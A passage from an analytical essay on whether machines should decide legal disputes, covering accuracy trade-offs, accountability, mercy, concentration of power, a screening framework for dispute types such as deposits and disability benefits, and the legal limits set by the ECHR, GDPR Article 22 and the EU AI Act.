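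Keeping both processes open avoids most of the conflict, but the scheme must then keep paying its adjudicators. If it charges extra for them, only tenants with money will keep the more accurate process. Levesque (2024) calls this kind of division "analog privilege", in which most people get "economy-class approximations" and the well-off get premium human service.

If the calculation counts only successes, it can justify a machine that is less accurate than a coin toss. With 6,000 users, a machine that was right 47% of the time would give 2,820 tenants what they are owed, as many as the human process does, but it would wrongly refuse 3,180. A scheme therefore needs a minimum accuracy as well as a target for access.

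The doubling in use is also an assumption. Tenants may stay away because they have never heard of the scheme or fear a bad reference, and a faster adjudicator would solve neither problem. If a simpler form brought 6,000 tenants to the human process, 5,640 would get what they are owed, so the case for the machine depends on whether human adjudicators could handle the extra work at a reasonable cost. The figures also leave out the effect on landlords. An easier process will attract some bad claims, and the machine will wrongly grant some of them.

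### Nobody to answer for the decision

One objection to giving a machine the final word is that a legitimate binding decision has to come from someone who can answer for it and who shares the human condition. Unlike a machine, a human judge can face questions, criticism and discipline, and knows what it is like to lose money, a home or a relative.

Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, imagine discovering that the head of the US Supreme Court was a machine all along. They draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that following a rule means taking part in the social practices that surround it. They think a machine that never had a childhood or lived among people would be hard to accept as a real participant in those practices.

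Volokh replies that people need wise and compassionate judgments more than they need judges with those qualities. If a blind panel finds the software's sentences more compassionate than a human judge's, it shouldn't matter that the software feels nothing. He admits that the software's published reasons may not be what produced the result, but adds that human judges often can't say with confidence why they believed one witness over another.

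That reply deals with the quality of decisions better than with responsibility for them. A judge who knowingly gives false reasons does wrong, and others can blame her. When software gives reasons that had nothing to do with the result, the blame must fall on the people who built it, chose it or ran it. They can accept it in advance, for instance by naming a responsible official and agreeing to pay for errors. That may well be enough for many people who lose £200. But a parent who loses custody of a child may want a person to have considered the case and taken responsibility for the outcome, and compensation doesn't provide that.

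### Law that stops developing

Judges develop the law by deciding cases that existing rules don't clearly cover. If machines trained on past decisions took over, the law might stay as it was when their training ended. Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, accepts that this may be fine for a while, but he is more worried about later generations, who may be unable to check the machine's decisions and so unable to influence the law through their own thinking.

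Volokh would replace each AI judge every three years, after a new round of tests against the software then available. The evaluators could serve staggered terms of eighteen years, so that the law would follow lasting changes in values but not every public mood. An all-human council could review the most divisive cases. Huq sees some value in leaving legal rules open for a later human decision-maker to revise, but he doubts that this person must also decide each individual case.

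Together these replies are fairly convincing for small disputes. A deposit adjudication rarely makes new law, so the law loses little if a machine takes it over. The risk comes from removing people from all the lower levels at once. Appeal judges learn about new problems from the cases that reach them, and they learn to judge by deciding smaller cases first. Volokh himself mentions that AI judging may leave fewer people who know the law well. His panels of retired judges would then be hard to fill.

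### Less room for mercy

Suppose a tenant appeals two days late because she was in hospital. A strict deadline would bar her appeal, while an adjudicator with discretion could still hear it. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), the American legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman call a system that favours standard rules over discretion "codified justice" and one that relies on discretionary moral judgment "equitable justice".

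One argument against AI adjudication concerns its effect on people's values as well as the limits of the software. AI adjudication is efficient and appears impartial, which makes codified justice more attractive. As institutions adopt it, officials and the public come to value uniformity more and discretion less, which makes further automation easier to accept. Mercy can therefore become rarer even if nobody decides to abolish it.

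In a draft that Volokh quotes, Re and Solow-Niederman leave open whether programmers could write code that corrects a rule when it produces an unjust result. Large language models have made that doubt less serious, since they can read a letter from a hospital and weigh it as an excuse. Volokh adds that evaluators could score opinions for compassion. But scoring doesn't stop values from shifting, because the evaluators' values can shift too. After ten years of uniform decisions, a panel of evaluators may mark an exception for a tenant who was in hospital as an error.

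Discretion can also harm litigants. Volokh lists prejudices in favour of good-looking people, lawyers who are the judge's friends, and litigants with sympathetic but legally irrelevant life stories. Some of what looks like mercy is favouritism, which disadvantages people without a moving story. A scheme can keep equitable justice without giving every adjudicator broad discretion if it lets a person make exceptions on published grounds and records each one.

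### Power for whoever builds the system

In the imagined deposit scheme, a corrupt adjudicator can distort only the 500 disputes they handle each year, while someone who changes the software's instructions can affect all 10,000. A change that tipped one case in fifty towards landlords would alter 200 outcomes a year, and no single tenant could see the pattern. The people who control the software therefore have control over outcomes, and they may be neither impartial nor chosen by the parties. That is a reason not to give a machine the final word, even if it is accurate today.

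The danger extends beyond any one scheme. Vos (2026) points out in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* that the most widely used language models are American and centred on English, which creates problems for users elsewhere.

Huq shares the concern about power but thinks a right to a human decision is a poor remedy. He argues that scattered individuals seldom use their rights together against a large organisation, and cites half a century of experience with procedural rights in American criminal justice. He would rather break up concentrated power directly.

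Volokh responds by proposing testing, which can be more thorough for software than for people. A tester can submit the same case twice, changing only a witness's race or sex, and have the software forget the first submission, which a human judge would remember. Still, a test covers only the version of the software tested, so somebody independent has to control later changes. Volokh considers hacking and the exploitation of glitches among the most serious practical problems with AI judges.

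### What a perfect machine would leave unsolved

If a machine made no errors of fact or law, reported its real reasons and cost nothing to run, complaints about invented citations, biased training data and unexplained decisions would no longer apply to it. The remaining objections would be about its authority to decide, and further technical progress couldn't answer them.

| Objection | Would better software answer it? | What else could help |
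|---|---|---|
| It makes mistakes or is biased | Yes, if tests confirm the improvement | Appeals |
| Its stated reasons aren't the real ones | Yes, in principle | Review of the evidence by a person |
| It can't weigh vague standards or excuses | Largely | A human power to make exceptions |
| It applies outdated law | Partly: it can follow changes but has no authority to choose them | Human appeal courts and legislatures |
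| Its owner gains power over outcomes | No | Independent control of changes, more than one supplier |
| No person takes responsibility for judging the case | No | A human decision, or the party's willingness to do without one |
| It binds people who object to it | No | Consent, or a decision by a legislature |

The objection about power could even grow stronger as the software improved, because people would rely on it more and check it less. Better accuracy figures could not change the conclusion for someone who accepts the last two objections for a given kind of dispute, so there is no reason to wait for them. Anyone who rejects those objections should say how accurate the software would have to be.

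### Vos's prediction and his condition

Vos expects machines to become as reliable as judges in many areas but still wants to limit their power. He once said people would never accept machines making peculiarly human or emotional decisions about their lives, but in May 2025 he called that statement "perhaps too unequivocal". He said some people may prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a decision about child custody or the end of a life. He also recalled a school debate in which most people thought the public would never accept speed cameras.

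In the same speech he said that court decisions differ from other decisions about people's lives because they are final. If a government department gets a pension wrong, the pensioner can go to court, but a court's decision is "the end of the road". He also argued that machines cannot feel empathy or show mercy, and that people value the idiosyncrasies of human judges. He conceded that his point about finality is weaker if the losing party can still appeal to a human judge.

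By October 2025 he was saying that nobody could really tell him why AI should not assess damages for personal injuries. The software would need a couple of minutes, while a court hearing might take two years to arrange. His arguments against it were the finality of judicial decisions, the lack of human empathy and insight, and the risk to the development of the law.

His predictions became firmer in 2026. In April, Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, called it inevitable for economic reasons that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions. At first they would decide cases only with the parties' agreement, but he expected that acceptance to "rapidly become automatic". He argued that people should give up a human judicial decision only with fully informed consent, and after a careful debate followed by legislation. He also expects people to remain necessary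 for final appeals about basic rights, for developing legal principles and for maintaining confidence in the system. Machines decide quickly, but people need time to understand and accept a decision, and he thinks other people will have to help them do so.

In August 2026 Vos told an audience in Sydney that AI would inevitably be the judicial decision-maker "in some fields in some places". He suggested damages for personal injury and medical negligence, and share valuations in shareholder disputes, as early candidates. He also thinks people will probably come to accept machine-enabled resolution of small disputes at first instance. He sees no objection in principle to competent businesses agreeing to AI arbitration, but thinks courts should not impose machine-made decisions on people who haven't given fully informed consent. Changing the right to a human judge would require legislation, and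 he leaves open whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human. He doubts that an AI could be an independent and impartial tribunal under human rights law, though others disagree.

Some of his evidence is weak. To show that people already accept machine-made decisions, he cites eBay's 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them resolved without human intervention. Those old figures include settlements between buyers and sellers, so they don't show how many people accepted a decision by a machine.

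His own predictions also cast doubt on his condition. Consent protects a claimant only if the human alternative is good enough to choose. If she can have a machine's decision in minutes or a judge's in two years, she may fully understand the choice and still feel that she has none.

Another difficulty, which Vos calls the hardest in this area, is distinguishing machine-made decisions from machine-assisted ones. Vos expects time and cost to push a judge who receives 1,000 recommendations from a machine into approving them. A court could then avoid the need for consent by having a judge sign the decisions and calling them assisted. The consent requirement will work only if it covers decisions that nobody has really judged, whoever signed them.

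### Leaving the close calls to people

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago who has tested language models on judicial tasks, would like humans to decide close cases. Human judgment may matter most in these cases, where the law or the evidence supports more than one answer. Humans would also continue to decide the hardest questions, which are often the ones that develop the law.

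It could also save a lot of time. If only 1,000 of the imagined scheme's 10,000 disputes were close calls and a machine decided the rest, the scheme's two reviewers could spend more than three hours on each close call, instead of 19 minutes on every dispute.

But someone first has to identify the close calls. If the machine does this, it has the final word in every case it treats as easy. Suppose it misses the tenant's message about the radiator. With only a wine-coloured stain and a landlord's claim to consider, it would treat the case as easy and not send it to a person. A human reviewer would have to check a random sample of the easy cases too, and the parties would need a way to say that theirs wasn't easy.

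## Choosing which disputes a machine may decide

The kinds of dispute a machine may decide have to be chosen before close cases can be separated from easy ones. The test here is whether software could decide that kind of dispute at level 4, where its decision takes effect unless a party appeals to a person. Software can still inform the parties, propose outcomes or write drafts in disputes that fail this test. Even when a kind of dispute passes, the law, a lack of consent from the parties or the software's test results may still rule out a machine decision.

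"Housing" is too broad a category to screen, since a dispute over a stained carpet has little in common with an eviction except that both involve a landlord and a tenant. Even a single lawsuit can contain one question that suits a machine and another that doesn't. After a car crash, for example, the court may have to decide who ran the red light and how much the victim lost in wages, and it makes sense to screen those two decisions separately.

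### Seven questions to ask

| Question | What speaks for a machine | What speaks against it or rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| What does a wrong decision do to the loser, and can anyone undo it? | The loser is out of pocket for a while and can get the money back | Someone loses a home, a livelihood or care before a person can step in |
| How much discretion does the rule leave? | Adjudicators who agree on the facts nearly always reach the same result | The adjudicator has to choose between values or decide whether to show mercy |
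| Does the case turn on whether a witness is believable? | Documents, photographs or data settle most cases | A human adjudicator would want to question the witness |
| Are there enough past decisions of known quality? | There are thousands, and independent experts have checked a sample | There are few, or nobody has checked them |
| How new is the question? | The same few issues keep coming back | A law, a product or a kind of evidence is new |
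| How unequal are the parties? | Both have similar information, money and experience | One party wrote the contract and holds most of the evidence |
| How long do people wait now? | Claimants wait months for money they need | The wait is short, or it protects the weaker party |

How much discretion a rule leaves is easy to misjudge from its wording, but a scheme can measure it by giving several adjudicators the same twenty files, with the facts already settled, and comparing their awards. If they all award between £190 and £210 for the same carpet, the rule leaves little discretion. If the awards run from nothing to £400, either the rule is vague or some of the adjudicators are careless. A machine would make the awards more uniform either way, but it would make them more correct only if the cause was carelessness.

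The law firm Travers Smith doubts that AI can judge the credibility of evidence or decide whether someone acted reasonably. The doubt about credibility matters most in disputes where a human adjudicator would hear witnesses, and adjudicators don't hear witnesses in deposit disputes.

### Vetoes and trade-offs

An answer should count as a veto if good answers to the other questions do nothing to solve the problem. Serious, irreversible harm is the clearest example. If a family has lost its home, it doesn't help them that the decision was quick, cheap and based on a simple rule. The need to question a witness is also a veto, because software that works only from the file can't make up for evidence that nobody has collected.

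A lack of checked decisions also rules out using a machine, because without them nobody can estimate how often it would be wrong. This obstacle is often temporary, since a scheme can pay experts to decide a few hundred cases independently.

When a dispute raises a new kind of question, a person should decide that case, but the machine can keep deciding the rest of the category. For example, the first deposit dispute about a damaged car charger should go to a person, while the machine continues to handle disputes about carpets. Travers Smith argues that new fact patterns call for creativity that AI models have yet to show. Newer models may weaken that argument, but someone with authority still has to choose the rule for chargers.

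A scheme can trade discretion, inequality and waiting time against each other. It might accept a slightly vaguer rule to end a two-year wait, or offer tenants free advice to make up for the landlord's experience. But a long wait should never override a veto. Vos warned in Edinburgh that pressure to adopt machine-made decisions will be especially strong where courts have many cases, and that whether those cases are suitable may get too little attention as a result. A backlog is a reason to add capacity, which a court can also do by hiring adjudicators.

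Averaging the answers hides all of this. Suppose an official scores two kinds of dispute from 0 to 10 on each question, with 10 most strongly favouring a decision by machine. The scores are invented.

| | Deposit dispute | Eviction for unpaid rent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 8 | 0 |
| Discretion | 6 | 8 |
| Credibility | 6 | 8 |
| Past decisions | 6 | 9 |
| Novelty | 8 | 9 |
| Inequality | 4 | 3 |
| Waiting time | 6 | 10 |
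| Average | 6.3 | 6.7 |

Eviction comes out ahead, even though it has the worst possible score for harm. The average also creates a bad incentive, because a court that cut its staff would lengthen waits, raising the waiting-time score and making every kind of dispute look more suitable for a machine.

### Small sums with large consequences

Many schemes would start with low-value disputes, assuming that mistakes there do little damage. That is often true of disputes over a parcel or a carpet, but a decision can lead to a loss much larger than the sum in dispute.

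A tenant may lose her home over £900 in unpaid rent. An online seller may earn £2,000 a month through a marketplace until its software closes her account after a dispute over a £30 refund. If her appeal takes ten weeks, she loses about £4,600 in income, and winning may not bring back her customers. If a bank closes an account with £40 in it, the holder may have nowhere to receive wages.

A screening procedure has to cover all the consequences of a decision, including entries on a person's record. If deposit schemes shared their findings with future landlords, a £50 deduction for a stain could prevent a tenant from renting her next flat.

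A dispute's high value doesn't by itself rule out a decision by machine. Two large companies may be able to absorb a wrong decision about £5 million more easily than a tenant can absorb one about £400.

### Personal injury damages and the French experience

Vos's preferred candidate for machine decision is damages for personal injury. In support, Vos (2026), in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, quotes a report on AI and civil justice by Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, which recommends that algorithmic systems, including AI, "should also be considered in compensation litigation". By his account, the report also treats calculating damages as largely mechanical once software has access to every relevant recent judgment.

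The recommendation supports machine judges less strongly than it may appear to. It calls for considering such systems and leaves open who would decide. A court could follow it by using a level 1 tool that shows both sides a likely range.

The French justice ministry tried to build such a tool, called DataJust. The Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* (2020) authorised the ministry to process personal data for two years to develop the algorithm. Its purposes included creating an indicative compensation scale and helping parties estimate what their claims were worth.

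The judgments also had to be annotated, and the project had a team of six lawyers to do this, according to slides from the Ministère de la Justice (2022). The project needed details of the victim, the accident, the injuries and their lasting effects, and, for each category of damage, the sums claimed, offered and awarded, along with the judge's reasons. Lawyers strongly criticised the project. The ministry decided to abandon DataJust in January 2022, according to the news site ActuIA, which cites the magazine Acteurs Publics.

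Past awards are also a doubtful guide to correct ones. In *Datajust*, the ministry official Deleris (2020) explains that the government wanted to harmonise compensation because it varied so much, for instance with the type of event that caused the injury. A model trained on those awards would learn the variation the government wanted to reduce.

Petitprez and Bigot, in *Standard humain ou standardisation algorithmique de l’évaluation du dommage corporel ?*, describe programs that read past judgments and calculate a likely range of awards for each category of damage. In a hypothetical case where courts have awarded between €8,000 and €20,000 for similar scars, a program can report that range, but an adjudicator still has to justify one figure within it.

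DataJust covered the part of the calculation where adjudicators have the most discretion. In its answer to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the ministry described a scale for non-financial harm, such as suffering. Lost wages are easier to calculate, since an adjudicator can often work them out from payslips and dates.

The categories can also change. French courts classify injury damage using a list called the Dintilhac nomenclature. On 2 November 2026, a working group delivered a report on revising it, according to the Cour de cassation's *Révision de la nomenclature Dintilhac* (2026). If courts adopt new categories, somebody will have to relabel the old awards before software can be trained on them.

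A sensible first step would be to let a machine calculate lost past wages and medical bills after minor injuries, once the parties agree on who was at fault. Compensation for suffering could stay at level 1 or 2. A person should still decide awards for lifelong care, because an award that is too small can leave someone without help for decades.

### Other candidates

Valuing a stake in a company can involve a legal question as well as arithmetic. If a company is worth £1 million, a 20% stake is worth £200,000 before any discount. But a small shareholder can't control the company, so a buyer might demand a 30% discount and pay only £140,000. Whether the discount applies depends on the contract or the law, and a machine shouldn't decide that question just because it can do the calculation. Travers Smith considers expert determination in narrow fields one of the processes most likely to be automated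 early, provided there is good training data. If the parties fix the valuation date, the accounts and the discount in advance, a machine is fairly well suited to decide the rest.

Documents-only construction claims do well on several of the seven questions. Two construction lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) point out that these claims are usually small, fairly standardised and governed by well-developed contracts. Even among these claims, the first version of the AI Arbitrator excluded those with complicated facts. The lawyers also call its collection of past cases relatively unique, and say the need to find similar collections elsewhere is an obstacle to expansion. Still, a dispute decided without a hearing can depend on credibility. In the drywall example, it may be impossible to interpret the site manager's "go ahead" without asking him what he meant.

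Unpaid invoices fit Travers Smith's suggestion of starting with simple, low-value claims between businesses where the facts are largely undisputed. The danger is treating silence as agreement. A customer may not answer because it has no defence, or because the claim went to an old address. The software should therefore require proof that the claim was delivered before it rules against a silent customer. If the customer replies that the goods were faulty, the software can no longer decide the case from the invoice alone.

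Parcel claims involve small sums that a carrier can easily repay, and the tracking data often answers the main question. But the carrier holds that data, and a scan marked "delivered" doesn't prove that the driver went to the right door. A machine could decide these claims if the customer can see the scan and add evidence, such as a photograph showing that their door isn't the one in the driver's picture.

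Official projects have been more cautious than these proposals. Quebec's Superior Court ran an AI pilot with 22 judges from 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026. Droit-inc's *Les juges de la Cour supérieure conquis par l’IA* (2026) reports that the court allowed the nine AI tools to be used to revise text, translate and find legislation, but not to draft judgments or interpret the law. Of the volunteer judges, 89% wanted to keep the tools, and none reported that the tools had influenced a decision. These self-reports are little evidence of whether a machine could decide cases, because the pilot did not test that.

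A working group at the Cour de cassation (2025), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, studied possible uses of AI. It did not list help with deciding cases among the needs it found (Vie publique, *Intelligence artificielle et justice*, 2025). Vos told his Sydney audience that the Standing International Forum of Commercial Courts is trying to draw up principles for machine-made and machine-assisted decisions in commercial disputes (Legal Futures, *Vos*).

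### A deposit and a disability benefit

We can compare the £400 carpet dispute with an invented benefit case. A woman with multiple sclerosis receives £110 a week to help with the costs of her disability. After a routine review, the benefits agency must decide whether to end the payments. An appeal takes 26 weeks.

| Question | £400 deposit | £110 a week in disability benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The scheme or the landlord can repay the tenant, though she may need the money for her next deposit | She loses £2,860 before the appeal, and back pay can't replace the care she went without |
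| Discretion | Some, over fair wear and tear | Considerable, because her abilities change from day to day |
| Credibility | Wine or radiator, but a person would also decide on paper | Much depends on her own account of her bad days |
| Past decisions | 10,000 a year, once experts have checked a sample | Probably many, but a refusal that nobody appealed may still be wrong |
| Novelty | Low for carpets | Low for the rule, but her combination of symptoms may be unusual |
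| Inequality | The landlord often has more experience | The agency wrote the form, holds the file and saves money if she loses |
| Waiting time | Ten weeks, while both parties wait for the money | She keeps receiving the benefit during the review, so speed mainly helps the agency |
| Result | Possible at level 4 after testing, with new questions sent to a person | No machine-made decision to end the benefit |

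In the benefit case, the harm to the claimant is enough to rule out a decision by a machine, and so is the likely need to hear from her. Her right to appeal doesn't prevent the harm, because her payments stop while she waits for the outcome. She would be safer if the agency kept paying until the appeal was over, but only if she appealed. Someone too ill to open her post would still lose the benefit without any person having judged her case. Some people also give in to official demands they could have fought, as happened under Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering supposed benefit overpayments.

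The agency could still let software continue benefits, as long as only a person could end them. Suppose it reviews 10,000 people a year and the software wrongly continues payments to 200 of them. At £5,720 each, that would cost about £1.1 million a year until the next review. If the software could also end benefits, a similar number of disabled people could be left without money they are entitled to, and the agency can absorb a mistake far more easily than they can. However, staff who see only the cases the software didn't approve may start to assume that all of those benefits should end, so the agency should mix in some cases the software would have continued and not tell staff which ones.

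## Checking whether public law and data law allow it

The law may require a person to decide a kind of dispute that suits a machine well, or allow a machine to decide one that does not. For example, section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions in place of an official, provided that an official is responsible for running it. British law could therefore allow a computer to end a disability benefit, which the screening ruled out.

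It helps to take the legal questions in this order, because each answer determines which of the later ones matter:

1. Is the decision-maker a court, a public body or a company?
2. Does a statute require a person to decide, or expressly allow a machine to?
3. Is the decision solely automated, and does it have a legal or similarly serious effect on an individual?
4. If so, which exception allows it?
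5. What safeguards come with that exception?

Fair-trial rights mainly bind courts and public bodies, while data protection law binds anyone who handles personal data, including companies. Arbitration adds its own rules on consent and enforcement. This section describes the rules in place in December 2026.

### Can a machine be a tribunal?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) gives everyone the right to a fair and public hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law" when a court decides their civil rights or a criminal charge against them. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) uses nearly the same words and adds that the tribunal must be competent. Neither treaty states that a tribunal must consist of people.

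Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, nevertheless argues in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025) that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge". She adds that small claims can matter a great deal to the people who bring them, and that those people should not have to give up human adjudication. She also points out that the UN Human Rights Committee treats the right to such a tribunal as absolute. If that right includes a human judge, a backlog can't justify an exception.

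A Special Rapporteur's reports carry weight but don't bind states. Satterthwaite supports this claim mainly with the views of judges she consulted. Some stressed that family cases need human understanding, some stressed the dignity of a person accused of a crime, and others argued that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. The last argument is the weakest, because language models now write reasoned decisions, although the reasons may not be what produced the result. Her word "access" also leaves open whether a machine may decide first, since a litigant who can easily appeal from the machine to a human judge still has access to one.

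Vos reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In his May 2025 speech in Durham, he first argued that machines can only imitate independence because they depend on their training, but he conceded that people are also products of their education and upbringing. He therefore relied instead on his familiar point about the empathy and idiosyncrasies of human judges, and said he could see both sides of the argument.

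Vos's concern about empathy fits better under the right to a fair hearing, where one of his critics puts it, than under independence and impartiality. Lawyers test independence by asking whether anyone can put improper pressure on a tribunal, and impartiality by asking whether it is biased or appears to be. A judge without empathy may be a bad judge, but she isn't biased for that reason.

Górski (2023) argues in *Why a Human Court* that independence means freedom from undue interference, and that a judge doesn't lose it by relying on what she has learned. A government that tampered with a machine's training data would be doing the same wrong as one that pressured a judge. He thinks that with good technical safeguards, a machine is no more likely than a person to fail this part of the test.

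Górski thinks the machine fails on fairness instead. The European Court of Human Rights requires a tribunal to examine properly the arguments and evidence of both sides. In *Cupiał v. Poland*, for example, it criticised national courts for making no effort to analyse an applicant's allegations. Górski accepts that software could meet this duty for undisputed invoices. He doubts that it could when nobody can predict what the evidence will be, or when the result depends on current social attitudes, such as how much exaggeration the public tolerates in criticism.

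Górski was writing about the AI of 2023. A language model that reads the tenant's message about the radiator is examining evidence that no designer specified in advance. A scheme can now largely test whether the model examines that evidence properly. His point about social attitudes is harder to test, but it matters less in disputes about carpets than in disputes about free speech.

The Lithuanian jurist Vytautas Mizaras also disagrees with Vos on independence. In a seminar speech at the European Court of Human Rights, *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to a Fair Trial*, Mizaras (2025) listed independence and impartiality among the guarantees that AI could preserve to some extent. He was more worried about equal treatment of the parties, reasoned judgments and public hearings. He observed that the simple cases that might go to a machine often have only one level of court, and that the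 parties in them are entitled to an oral hearing, which would be hard for a machine to provide. He concluded that an autonomous "e-judge" wasn't feasible with the technology of the time. But he could not rule one out for small, repetitive cases with clear outcomes, because the Court interprets the Convention as a "living instrument" that changes with society. The speech has no legal force.

Other writers would keep the human judge for reasons that better software may not remove. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, rejects the idea that biased humans and biased machines are equally problematic. She relies on psychological research showing that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily if they had a chance to speak and felt the authority treated them with respect. This has some legal relevance, because a tribunal must both be impartial and appear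 so to a reasonable observer. But people's impressions of machines can change, so her argument supports caution more than a permanent rule.

*AI in the Courtroom* interprets Article 6 in light of human dignity, which it says protects people from dehumanising treatment, such as being judged without empathy. Farooqui (2026), in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (the right to be judged by a human), argues that both treaties already implicitly require human adjudication and should do so explicitly. Under the current wording, a court could decide that they do not require it.

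I would expect the dispute to end with a court ruling on a real case, and until then the risks are lopsided.

A court should assume for now that the law does not allow it to impose a final machine-made judgment on someone who objects. If that assumption is wrong, the court will have lost some time and money by keeping its human judges, but if it uses software and later learns that the law forbade it, it may have to reopen every judgment the software issued.

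### Whether a later human hearing is enough

A machine's first decision is easier to defend if a proper court can replace it. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a professional body could decide first without all the guarantees of Article 6, provided that a court with full power over the facts and the law could review the case. A year later, in *De Cubber v. Belgium*, the European Court refused to apply the same reasoning to an ordinary criminal court, which had to provide those guarantees itself.

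Neither case involved software, but they suggest that a level 4 decision is safer in a benefits agency or a professional body than in a court, and that the appeal has to cover the facts. If a court could only check whether the agency followed its own procedure, nobody independent would look at the claimant's evidence.

People must also be able to use the appeal in practice. The Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles* cites a 2015 resolution in which the Council's Parliamentary Assembly called for users of online dispute resolution to keep access to a judicial appeal that satisfies Article 6. It also cites *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because a French court had insisted on electronic filing despite the practical obstacles. An agency that accepts appeals only through a faulty online form could face the same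 objection.

Software can raise Article 6 problems even when it doesn't decide cases. Satterthwaite describes a Polish system that assigns judges to cases at random. In a single draw, it gave one judge 56 cases and others few or none, and the authorities had not published its source code. A Warsaw court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) about the system in February 2025. A court that uses secret software to assign human judges still has to show that nobody can rig the assignments.

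### Constitutions and statutes that name the decision-maker

National law may settle the question before the treaties become relevant. Kamil Zaradkiewicz, a Polish Supreme Court judge, explains in *Robot Judge and the Right to a Fair Trial* (2026) that lawyers have always taken the word "judges" in Poland's constitution to mean natural persons, though no provision expressly requires this. He quotes the German scholar Anna Bernzen, who notes that an automatic system draws no salary and cannot retire, "but it can be switched off". A similar problem would arise in the United States, where the Constitution protects federal judges' pay and tenure.

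Not everyone thinks a constitution would have to change. Zaradkiewicz reports Lydia Wolff's argument that Germany's Basic Law shows only that a human judge is permissible, and that the legislature could introduce machine judges by amending ordinary statutes. On either view, machine judges require legislation, so a court can't introduce them on its own.

Some legislatures have already allowed automation in uncontested cases. Under section 689 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, courts may process payment orders by machine. A creditor applies for the order, and if the debtor objects, the case can go to ordinary proceedings before a judge. In England and Wales, section 3 of the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 allows automatic online convictions for minor offences that ministers specify. The accused has to plead guilty and agree to the procedure, and neither this statute nor the German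 one lets a machine decide between conflicting accounts.

Other statutes limit automation by the type of decision. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the rule leaves no discretion or room for judgment. A French law of 2016, as amended in 2019, forbids online mediation and arbitration services to rely solely on algorithmic processing of personal data. A company therefore could not offer a level 4 arbitration service to French consumers, even if they had agreed to it.

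### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

If no statute settles the matter, the next step in the EU is to check Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to a decision about an individual that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Any kind of software counts, whether it is a language model or a formula that multiplies the price of a carpet by its remaining life.

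The article protects people, not companies. In a deposit dispute, it protects the tenant and a landlord who lets out a flat in his own name, but not a property company, so a scheme may owe safeguards to only one of the parties. A dispute between two construction companies about drywall will usually fall outside the article.

A binding award of £200 changes what two people owe each other, so it has a legal effect. A £10 refund on a marketplace is harder to classify. Closing the account of someone who earns her living there is much more likely to count as significant.

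In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies without anyone having to invoke it. The case began when a lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise borrowers could be left without an explanation from either company, because the agency could deny that it had decided anything and the lender could be unable to explain the score.

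SCHUFA matters for software at level 3. If a company supplies recommended awards to a deposit scheme, and the scheme's adjudicators adopt nearly all of them without opening the files, data law may treat the supplier as making the decisions, even though a person signs each one. The judgment was about credit scores and contracts, so this extends it, but the same gap in protection would exist without the extension. How much a person must do for their involvement to be meaningful is a question about how to design human review.

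A solely automated decision is lawful under Article 22 only if one of three exceptions applies.

The decision may be necessary for a contract between the individual and the organisation that uses the data. A deposit scheme that has used human adjudicators for years would find this hard to show, because it has already worked without automation. Convenience and lower costs don't make automation necessary.

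EU or national law may authorise the decision, as long as that law also protects the individual's rights and interests. A public body would naturally rely on such a law. A minister's announcement isn't enough, and a general power to run a benefits system may not be either.

The individual's explicit consent is another exception. If a scheme relies on it and the landlord and tenant are both individuals, both must consent.

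Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the individual obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This makes it very hard to use level 5 lawfully for individuals in the EU unless a specific law authorises it. The GDPR also entitles people to information about how the decision was made.

A stricter rule applies to data on health, religion, ethnic origin and several other subjects. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or on the basis of a law that serves a substantial public interest. This rule can affect schemes that were never meant to handle health data. If 600 of the imagined scheme's 10,000 tenants explained that they reported a leak late because they were ill, the scheme would need their explicit consent before the software could consider that excuse, or a person would have to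 decide their cases. If the software ignored the illness to comply with the law, it would leave out the tenants' best argument.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. Under the proposal, an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The legislation that postponed parts of the AI Act in July 2026 is separate from this proposal and didn't change Article 22.

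### Extra EU rules for courts, platforms and couriers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Point 8 of its Annex III classifies as high-risk any AI system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which Recital 61 limits to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. An AI system used in this way by a scheme that issues binding awards would therefore be high-risk.

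High-risk systems are allowed, but their providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A scheme that starts today should still ask its supplier how it will comply, since retraining a model or adding proper records later may be expensive.

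Point 8 refers to systems that "assist" a judicial authority, so read literally it doesn't cover a machine that replaces the judge. Vos told his Durham audience that it would be surprising if the definition left such machines out. Recital 61, which states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity", may explain why the drafters didn't mention them. A recital helps courts interpret the Act but can't create a ban by itself. The stronger obstacles to a machine judge in the EU are fair-trial rights, national law and Article 22.

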